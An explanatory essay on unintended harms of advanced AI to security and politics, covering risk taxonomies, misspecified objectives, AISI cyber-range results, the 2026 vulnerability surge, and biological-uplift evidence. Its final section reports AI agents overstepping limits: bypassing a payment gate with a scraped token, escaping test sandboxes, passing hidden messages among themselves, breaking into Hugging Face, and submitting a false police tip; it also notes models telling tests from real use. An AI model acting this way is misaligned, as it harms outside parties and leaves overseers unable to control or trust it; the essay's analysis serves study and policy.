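# Unintended harms of advanced AI to security and politics, and the case for regulating before they occur

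## How AI can harm security and politics without anyone intending it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the use of computers for tasks that ordinarily require human intelligence, such as writing text, recognising faces or finding flaws in software. Advanced AI systems can damage the security of people, computer networks and states, as well as political processes such as elections and public debate. Much of this damage is unintended, at least by the companies that build the systems. Economists and AI safety researchers disagree about whether governments should regulate before the damage appears or wait until they can see it.

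In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) writes that AI may have unintended consequences that harm security and political processes, citing the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Gans cites the economist Daron Acemoglu for the view that governments need to regulate AI pre-emptively. Gans spends one sentence on the harm, without describing how it would come about, and then builds an economic model that often favours liability over early bans. Acemoglu is more cautious than the citation suggests. In *Harms of AI* (2021), he lists damage to political discourse among the possible costs of AI's current path, but finds no conclusive evidence that these costs are imminent or substantial. The case for studying them early is that they may be hard or impossible to reverse.

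Pre-emptive regulation, which economists also call ex ante regulation, means rules that a government imposes before anyone has observed the harm they address. Examples include a ban on some type of AI system and a duty to assess a system's dangers before release. Reactive regulation, or ex post regulation, consists of rules, penalties or liability that follow an observed harm. Liability fits a little awkwardly, since a company that expects to pay for damage may take care in advance, even though it pays only afterwards.

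In most of Gans's historical examples, governments acted only after the harm had appeared. The chemist Thomas Midgley invented freon for refrigerators and anti-knock petrol for cars. Freon use released gases that enlarged the ozone hole, and the petrol spread lead pollution. In both cases governments decided the harm outweighed the benefit and forced a shift to alternatives that cost more at the time. Switching is not always so easy. Light-water nuclear reactors became dominant because engineers had developed them for submarines and private companies then invested in the same design, although heavy-water reactors were probably safer and at first cheaper to run.

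Lead pollution is also an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who decide to cause it. Gans treats harm from AI as an externality too, since firms that adopt a technology ignore the damage it does to others unless a regulator makes them take account of it. The definition includes damage that bad actors make worse. That breadth is convenient for an economist setting a tax, but anyone trying to prevent the harm needs to know whether someone intended it, and who.

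### Unintended by whom

A company might build a language model, a program that produces text, to help office workers write email. A fraudster could then use it to write messages that trick people into giving up their passwords. Only the fraudster intends this harm. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser. If an office worker asks an agent to tidy a database, it might delete records that the office needs, even though neither the worker nor the company intended that.

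*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes misuse from harm that originates in the AI system itself. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the paper's term for a system at least as good as the top one percent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks.) Misuse occurs when a user instructs a system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. Harm that originates in the system is either misalignment or a mistake. In misalignment, the system "knowingly" acts against the developer's intent, where "knowingly" is meant very loosely and includes biases picked up in training. In a mistake, the system lacks the relevant knowledge. For example, an agent running a power grid may burn out a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance.

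Shah and colleagues make this split for practical reasons. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, works well where there is no adversary, so they expect severe harm from mistakes to be significantly less likely than from misuse or misalignment. They also describe structural risks, which arise among many people, organisations or AI systems and could not have been prevented by changing any single one of them. They leave these aside as too hard for a developer to fix alone. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database compiled from earlier lists of AI risks, similarly records whose actions led to a risk and whether they were intentional, and adds the stage of a system's life at which the risk occurs.

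### Misuse, accident and structure

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), by the political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, gives an older division with only three parts. The first is misuse, where a person deliberately uses an AI system for a harmful end, such as making a fake video to disrupt an election. The second is accidents, where an AI system causes harm by behaving in a way its developer and user did not intend, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. Accidents include what the DeepMind scheme calls misalignment and mistakes.

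Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that analysts who considered only misuse and accidents were looking only at the most immediate causes of harm. They added structural risk, which is harm that arises when a technology changes the incentives or environment in which people act, even if nobody misuses it and nothing malfunctions. Their example is the European railway system before the First World War. Armies planned to move troops by rail on interlocking timetables, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On a prominent reading of the war's origins, this pressure helped turn a crisis full of uncertainty and defensive decisions into a general war. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, but the trains ran as intended, and the timetables could have this effect without anyone misusing them.

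One test for structural causes is to imagine that one person involved had been kinder, more careful or more competent. If the danger largely disappears, the cause was misuse or accident, but if it stays about the same, the cause was structural. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which skier set it off. In their nuclear example, if AI lets one state track another's missile submarines, both may feel pressure to strike early in a crisis, even if no AI system takes part in the fighting.

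The "flash crash" of 2010 is a fairly clear case of software causing unintended harm. Trading programs from many companies interacted in a way that wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. Critch and Russell (2023) use it in *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale risks from AI, to show how automated processes can cause harm when no one in particular is responsible for them. People stepped in and reversed the damage, but Critch and Russell warn that this may not always be possible with more powerful systems.

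### Overlap, and the trouble with the word "accident"

Real cases often have several causes. An Uber self-driving car killed someone in early 2018, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe concede that better engineering might have helped, but so would a change in the pressures on the engineers.

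Because of cases like this, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that draws on Zwetsloot's work, recommends treating structure as a way of looking at any risk rather than as a separate category. On that view, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. However, in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the machine learning researcher David Krueger (2023) considers the large majority of AI x-risk structural, like climate change. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a danger to humanity's survival or long-term future.)

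Krueger's main objection is to how the words "accident" and "misuse" assign blame. Calling a disaster an accident, Krueger argues, absolves developers who should have known better and who in some cases almost certainly did. Calling it misuse suggests that someone set out to cause it. Neither word fits a person who accepts some risk to everyone else in return for a large personal benefit. Rohin Shah, the lead author of the DeepMind paper, disagreed, replying that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To Shah, "structural" is the word that suggests nobody was in the wrong. Another researcher, Steven Byrnes, noted that the US presidential commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, the nuclear plant that partly melted down in 1979, assigned plenty of blame in its report.

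Shah and Byrnes seem right about ordinary usage: "accident" describes what happened and leaves open who is at fault. Krueger is right that a scheme with only two boxes has no good place for harm that someone foresaw and tolerated. Critch and Russell give such harm a category of its own, "willful indifference", for creators who allow widespread damage as a side effect of pursuing profit or influence. Law makes finer distinctions still. A comment on the *Clarifications* post lists five grades:

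- intent
- oblique intent, where the harm is a known side effect
- recklessness, where the person knew there was a chance of harm
- negligence, where the person should have known
- accident, where nobody could have expected the person to know

Only the top grade is plainly intended, so "unintended harm" can mean anything from a side effect that a company knew about to an event that no one could have predicted. The case for early rules is much easier to make for known side effects, because a regulator can write a rule only against something that somebody has foreseen.

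### Incomplete objectives

Russell (2014) argues in *Of myths and moonshine* that an AI system can cause harm by doing what it was told. People usually build an AI system by giving it an objective, a measure of success that the system tries to make as high as possible. If the objective depends on only some of the variables the system controls, the system will often push the others to extreme values. The result may be very bad if people care about one of those other variables. Russell compares this to the story of King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

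In a hypothetical case, an election office asks an AI agent to save as much staff time as possible each month. The agent can install a faster program for looking up voters or switch off the second password check on the voter database. Switching off the check makes break-ins more likely, and the expected damage is equivalent to 500 hours of work.

| Option | Hours saved (the stated goal) | Expected damage, in hours (left out) | Overall value |
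|---|---|---|---|
| Faster lookup program | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| No second password check | 50 | 500 | −450 |

The agent compares 50 with 40 and switches off the check. The office gains ten hours over the safer option but loses the equivalent of 500 to break-ins. No one attacked the system and nothing broke. The stated goal could have prevented this without being very accurate, if someone had thought to include break-ins. Counting them at even three percent of their true harm would have lowered the second option's score to 35, and the agent would have left the check on.

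*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states the general problem in symbols. Let $G_S(\pi)$ be the score of a plan $\pi$ on the specified goal, and $G_H(\pi)$ its score on what people want. The system looks for the plan with the highest $G_S$. This does no harm if $G_S$ ranks the plans in the same order as $G_H$, as it does when one is a rescaled version of the other. In the example, the two rankings are reversed. The paper cautions that a system may also fail because it did not learn the intended behaviour or because it behaves unreliably once in use, so a deleted database does not prove that the goal was badly written.

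Russell's "often" is an important qualification. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that the claim is plausible when a system maximises something but less obvious when it only has to reach an ordinary value. If the election office had asked for 40 hours and no more, the agent would have had no reason to prefer the dangerous option. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give the exact mathematical conditions under which endless optimisation of any incomplete goal drives overall value arbitrarily low. Resources are limited in their model, so more of what the goal mentions can mean less of what it omits. They also show that people can do better by updating the goal over time, but this assumes that people notice the damage while they can still change course.

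Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that most cases reported so far of systems exploiting a flawed objective are benign, and that developers can typically fix the objective. They prove that, for a fixed objective in a complex environment and under certain conditions, simple or even random behaviour is safe and catastrophe comes from extraordinary competence. If those conditions hold in the real world, which is a large assumption, a long record of harmless failures in weaker systems is poor evidence about stronger ones.

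Fixing incomplete objectives would not prevent misuse and might make it worse, because a system that reliably does what its user wants will also do so for a malicious user. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for making AI follow human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they see no reason in principle why every such technique must do so.

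### The 2018 forecast of malicious use

In February 2018, 26 researchers from universities, think tanks and companies published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), a forecast of how people would misuse AI that already existed or was plausible within five years. They started from the fact that AI is dual-use, meaning that the same capability serves both helpful and harmful ends. A program that finds flaws in software helps defenders repair them and attackers exploit them. A drone that delivers parcels need not differ much from one that delivers explosives. Researchers may therefore be unable to avoid work that others can turn to harm.

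Brundage and colleagues mainly predicted that attacks would become cheaper where AI replaced skilled human labour. More people could then carry out attacks, and do so more often, including against targets that were previously not worth the effort. Brundage and colleagues also expected attacks that no human could carry out unaided, and attacks on the weaknesses of AI systems themselves. They divided their predictions among three kinds of security.

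In digital security, they expected AI to weaken the trade-off between the scale of an attack and its effectiveness. Spear phishing, which tailors messages to one victim, works better than mass phishing but takes skilled labour. Automation could make it possible on a large scale, even for attackers who do not speak the victim's language. They also expected AI to speed up the discovery of software flaws and to imitate people's voices. In physical security, they predicted attacks that use swarms of drones or make self-driving cars crash. In political security, they predicted cheaper surveillance, propaganda aimed at individual voters, and realistic fake video, which could also make it easier for people to deny genuine recordings. They thought these political dangers were greatest in authoritarian states, but expected them to threaten truthful public debate in democracies as well.

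Brundage and colleagues had little evidence at the time and knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. They drew on experiments by security researchers, including a fully automated system from the firm ZeroFox that wrote tailored messages on Twitter and got a high rate of clicks. They also cited a survey at Black Hat, a security conference, in which 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within a year. Their scenarios were illustrations, not definitive forecasts, and mostly gave the direction of change without a probability, which makes the report's accuracy hard to judge. They left out structural risks, such as a race between competitors who cut corners on safety, though they called these risks "real, important, and urgent". They also analysed whether attackers or defenders would gain more in the long run, but did not settle the question.

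## How models built for useful work help attackers

In 2018, Brundage and colleagues left open whether AI would help attackers or defenders more. By late 2026, security agencies and researchers had gathered a good deal of evidence about cyberattacks but much less about biological weapons.

A software flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake that lets someone do what the owner never allowed, such as read private files. The software's maker can fix it by publishing an update called a patch. Because the search for flaws is dual-use, a software maker and an attacker may type the same request into the same model, so the model's developer cannot easily decide whom to refuse.

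Attack skill can also appear without anyone training a model for it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests the most capable models. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI sees attack skill increasingly as a by-product of general improvements in programming and in working without supervision. Breaking into a network takes a lot of ordinary computer work, such as reading code and recovering when something fails, so a company that builds a better programming assistant will probably also make it better at attacks.

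Whether a software flaw does damage depends on timing. Someone finds it, the software's maker writes and tests a patch, and each user installs it. Suppose attackers can first exploit a flaw on day $a$ and an organisation installs the patch on day $p$. The organisation is exposed for $p - a$ days, or not at all if the patch comes first. In an invented example, attackers need 30 days and the organisation needs 40, which leaves 10 days of exposure. AI then cuts the attackers' time to 3 days and the organisation's to 20. The organisation now patches twice as fast, but its exposure has risen to 17 days. It would have to patch within 3 days to be safe, so the steps that still need people matter a great deal.

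### Capability from February to December 2026

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) is an evidence review that experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide. It states that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. It also notes growing evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks. This evidence came from AI companies, whose analyses indicated that malicious actors and groups associated with states were using AI tools in their operations.

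AISI tracks attack skill by the length of the security tasks a model can complete alone, measured by how long they take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold per year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, or almost sixfold growth per year. Newer models then exceeded that projection too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, so any rule timed to the November estimate would have come too late.

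AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into by chaining many steps together. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reported that it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later became the second to finish.

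AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, it had no deliberate weak route for models to find. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. AISI published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

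| Model | Range | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | not given | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol only in July. Given only a goal, the two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do in its earlier ranges. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in such models changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

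The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some coverage compared that time with the five months AISI spent building the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares the time taken to pass a test with the time taken to build one, so it doesn't show how long human attackers would have needed.

### What the December test measured

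Zero Energy had automated protection, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders and responding to them, so the test does not show whether the models could have avoided detection or kept their access on a live network. Zorz (2026) lists further limits in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. AISI had switched off one Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The goal was also narrow. Unlike most companies' networks, this one had no cloud services or real users, which gave the models less to search but also fewer ways in.

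A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but in effect they started as intruders already inside the network. The result is therefore better evidence about moving through a network than about breaking into one from outside. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version. The error explains less of the gap between the models, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same network.

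The results may understate the models' abilities for other reasons too. The models had no internet access, and better supporting software or a bigger budget might have improved their performance. AISI also did not measure how much they could help a skilled human attacker. It describes the results as a lower bound.

OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability, the top level in its safety framework, and AISI said its results support that rating. Under OpenAI's published definition, a model can reach this level in two ways, one of which is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy fits this wording fairly well, although a hardened network with nobody defending it is an easier target than most people would picture.

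The other way is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. A test by the security company Irregular comes closer to measuring this, because it uses real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier, "Elite".

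AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. In public use, these safeguards make a model refuse or limit help with hacking. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards, and it offers a more permissive version only to approved security users, whom it continues to monitor. Criminals who use the public version should therefore get much less help than AISI's testers did.

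This protection is weaker for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because users can remove the safeguards. In 2025 the best open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models on cyber tasks, and AISI has since found a narrower gap. If the 2025 gap held, an open-weight model would match GPT-6.2 Astra between about May and September 2027. AISI cautions that its findings cannot be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps of 2026. If they do, the safeguards on the leading models will have given defenders several months to prepare.

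### Twice as many flaws

Defenders also use AI, and the number of published security flaws has risen sharply. Researchers and companies record these flaws in a public catalogue called CVE. The security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by 13 November, and another counter, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning. CVE.ICU counted 48,150 for all of 2025, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws. Only 442 of the entries, about half a percent, trace back to Anthropic, so the increase comes from many researchers and firms.

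VulnCheck finds that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws and that this share has stayed roughly stable. A stable share sounds reassuring, but it applies to a much larger total. With CVE.ICU's counts, the number of exploited flaws would be

$$48{,}150 \times 0.014 \approx 674 \text{ in 2025}, \qquad 97{,}664 \times 0.014 \approx 1{,}367 \text{ in 2026 by mid-November.}$$

The number doubles even though attackers are no more successful with any given flaw. For the number to stay at 674, the share would have had to fall to about 0.7%.

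Counts of exploited flaws disagree about whether exploitation has grown as fast as the number of published flaws. The American cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Researchers at Cisco Talos, a security research group, found that published flaws rose 105% in a year while additions to CISA's list rose only 37% (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*), so the share exploited fell by about a third. Google's figure for the growth in exploitation is almost 100% (Woollacott, 2026, *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*), which would leave that share nearly unchanged. Exploited flaws have increased on either count, but it is unclear whether they have doubled.

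None of these figures measures the number of victims, which varies widely by flaw: one in a popular program can expose thousands of organisations, but some may affect almost nobody. A high count can even be good news, since attackers can no longer secretly use a flaw that defenders have found and fixed. Microsoft's October update covered 1,415 flaws, compared with a monthly average of about 100 before June, and attackers had exploited only one of the 1,415 by the time the update came out. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) cited a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was, for now, helping research more than exploitation.

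The benefit depends on someone fixing the flaws AI finds. Anthropic runs a programme called Glasswing that uses its models to search for flaws, and it keeps a public ledger of the results. A critical review by VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). About 4% were therefore marked as fixed, though some of the rest may have patches that the ledger doesn't show. An attacker with a similar model can probably find the same flaws, and maintainers have to check each report and test each repair before a flaw is fixed.

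Users face a similar backlog, and an organisation that receives over a thousand patches in a month has to decide which to install first. The usual severity scores do not help much when so many flaws score highly. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, recommends that security teams also consider whether attackers are exploiting a flaw and how much a successful attack would harm the business.

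### PHP2Shell and the November outages

In October 2026, the rush to fix flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, caused trouble before any large attack did. On 21 October, PHP's developers released emergency patches for two critical flaws, later known as PHP2Shell. Security researchers had found them in audits that used models from OpenAI and Google, The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026).

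Word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before they were patched. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their websites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK had found no reports of mass exploitation (*PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026).

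The audits worked as intended, since the flaws that AI models found already existed and now have patches. The immediate harm was that people could not use websites they relied on, because organisations feared an attack. Each organisation acted sensibly given how fast it thought attackers might be. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's terms, this part of the harm was structural, because AI had changed the conditions under which everyone had to decide.

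Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, the bank JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The timing led many people to suspect AI. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (2026) that the government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack. Microsoft said that AI did not cause its outage.

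Officials linked AI to one of the outages, but only indirectly. Organisations were hurrying to patch flaws that AI had found, and a hurried patch can break the system it is meant to protect. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to this kind of patching. The director's explanation does not cover the grounded flights or the bank. If it is correct, AI helped to disrupt an intelligence agency without any attacker taking part.

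### Whether AI favours defenders

Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the NCSC said in its annual review in November that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own the systems, can change them and can decide what counts as normal behaviour. A four-week trial of AI on British government networks went well enough for officials to expand it to live systems, where the AI found hundreds of potential security problems, some of them critical. The government has also set aside £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive AI agents.

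Talos also expects the surge in published flaws to level off once AI has searched the limited supply of old code. This is plausible for programs that rarely change, but programmers keep writing new code with new flaws.

Six weeks before the annual review, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, had argued that AI currently favours attackers. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) sets out his reasoning. An attack either works or fails, which gives an automated system a clear signal to learn from, and defence often has no such signal. A failed attack does the attacker little harm, but a bad patch or a wrong firewall rule can take down the service it was meant to protect. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it, which slows defenders down. The NSA outage would be an example, if the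 director of national intelligence is right about its cause.

The annual review describes an advantage that defenders could have, but the NCSC says it "is not a given" and requires investment. Chismon, whose argument concerns the present, thinks defensive agents are not yet ready for organisations to rely on and that making them safe enough is an unsolved problem. Over the summer, models from four companies broke into real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

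When the annual review came out on 3 November, experts had not seen exploitation rise in step with the number of flaws. But on 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, with incidents in several sectors. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, explains that the attackers ran agents on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, but attackers can now find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

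Attackers seem to gain less from newly discovered flaws than the number of those flaws might suggest, and more from an inexpensive, continuous search for old mistakes. Brundage and colleagues predicted much of this, expecting AI to lower the cost of attacks and widen the range of targets. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC similarly judges that AI will probably leave attackers' goals unchanged while increasing their speed, scale and efficiency. The agency also considers it highly likely that by 2028 criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure, locking up systems to demand money.

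The attacking agents in the November findings are noisy and therefore easy to detect, which helps defenders at least until someone designs a stealthier one. The NCSC says that established good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, but many organisations do not follow it. Even state-linked hackers often get in through flaws that already have a patch. AI may well be a net benefit to organisations that can patch quickly and watch their own networks, but for those that run old systems and delay updates, it has mostly made attacks easier to carry out.

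Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, blames decades of "doing tech on the cheap". His colleague Ollie Whitehouse wrote in 2025 that companies know how to build secure products but don't have enough commercial incentive to do it. This looks like an externality, since customers bear much of the cost when attackers get in through a supplier's software. Limits on AI models are therefore only one way to reduce the damage. Another is to make software companies pay for insecure products, which would also help against human attackers. The British government plans to consult on such a rule.

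### Biological weapons

Biological knowledge is dual-use as well. A model that helps a student through an unfamiliar laboratory procedure could also help someone make a weapon. Developers worry most about novices, because there are far more of them than trained biologists. But a novice needs practical skill as well as information, and a model's exam results are weak evidence of whether it can teach that skill.

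In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either mid-2025 AI models or only ordinary internet resources. About 5% of the AI group completed a core set of biology tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet-only group, and the difference was not significant.

Those percentages amount to roughly four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results for individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from a reduction of about a quarter to a 2.6-fold increase. The trial is good evidence that these models did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers, but only weak evidence that they gave no help at all.

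Results for mid-2025 models may also be out of date. In AISI's cyber tests, a model from July 2026 failed every attempt to break into a network, but its successors succeeded every time a few months later. Models' ability to help with biology might not improve as quickly, because laboratory work depends on manual skill and equipment that better software does not supply. Only a new trial with current models could show whether the results still hold, and newer models will probably be out before it finishes.

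Bengio and colleagues noted that several companies, without waiting for such trials, released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. This is compatible with Hong and colleagues' result, since a trial can fail to find an effect that a company's tests cannot rule out. In September 2026 Anthropic went further in its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, treating that model as having reached the lower of its risk thresholds, which concerns chemical and biological weapons that already exist.

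In November, Anthropic judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the company's higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that tests of this kind would catch a sudden jump in capability before it happened. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release.

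## AI agents that take harmful actions nobody requested

In 2026, AI agents broke into outside computer systems and sent false information to the police while working on legitimate tasks for the companies that built them. These were accidents in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, since neither the developer nor the user intended the harm. The criminals behind the autumn's cyberattacks, by contrast, had directed their agents to attack a victim.

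### From an obstacle to a security incident

An Anthropic researcher was using Claude Mythos 5, one of the company's most capable models, for a statistics project. A state agency charged for some of the data. Claude obtained an access token, a kind of temporary pass, from the agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). *Anthropic's Claude Bypasses Payment Gate to Access Georgia Vote Counts* (Flores, 2026) seems to report the same case later in October. A newsletter item reposted by Sommer (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude changed no voting records and saw no individual voter's record.

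Such incidents tend to start when a person gives an agent a legitimate task and the agent meets an obstacle, such as a fee or a broken tool. The instruction describes the result the person wants but does not rule out every unacceptable way of getting it. The agent has tools that can get round the obstacle, and it uses them where a careful employee would stop and ask. Anthropic calls this "persistence". Open Magazine's *CLAUDE FOUND THE INTERNET* says an agent "can mistake ability for permission".

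Training can encourage this even if nobody rewards rule-breaking as such. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for completing a task and $s$ points for stopping to report that it cannot complete the task properly. If a workaround succeeds with probability $p$, it earns $p$ points on average, so training favours the workaround whenever

$$p > s.$$

If an agent scores nothing for stopping, it scores better on average by trying a workaround, even one that succeeds only one time in a hundred. Raising the score for stopping, $s$, to 0.3 would correct this for a weak agent, but not for one whose workarounds succeed half the time. For the stronger agent, the developer would also have to penalize forbidden methods, which requires detecting them.

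### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve hidden data, called the "flag". OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to see their full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without internet access, but they could install software through an internal package service.

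OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents left one another messages on the package service, although they had separate tasks and no permitted way to communicate. They also found previously unknown flaws in the service that let them reach the internet, where they looked for solutions to their tasks. On 9 July, one agent broke into a cloud application run by another company's customer. Over the next few days, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and ran code on dozens of its servers. An internal research model drove most of this activity.

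The agents obtained limited private data and credentials from Hugging Face, and some copied private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI (2026) later updated its report to add that the agents had also used four accounts on other services. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face found no unauthorised software changes that had reached users. Agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, but the company reported no effect on its customers' data.

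Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. The programmer Simon Willison points out that it did not yet know which model was responsible when it disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, ten days after the first outside break-in.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. In early July, heavy agent activity crashed the package service. The security team rebuilt it, but the leaders of that response did not know about the messages or understand their importance, and OpenAI resumed the tests. OpenAI also had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that the version of the monitors it had by August would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in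 at Hugging Face.

OpenAI locked away the research model, delayed some training and began building stronger sandboxes. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever it trains or tests a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with tools. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also training models to stop when a task is broken or impossible, and its graders increasingly assess how a model completed a task, as well as whether it did.

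### Anthropic's October report

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes milder cases. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, accessed data restricted by a token or fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

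The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Anthropic had assigned it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The instructions forbade it to buy anything, open an account, log in, give out personal data or send anything destructive, but did not rule out filling in and sending forms. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It filled in the tip form, claiming to recall someone near the scene who matched "the description", although the page contained no description.

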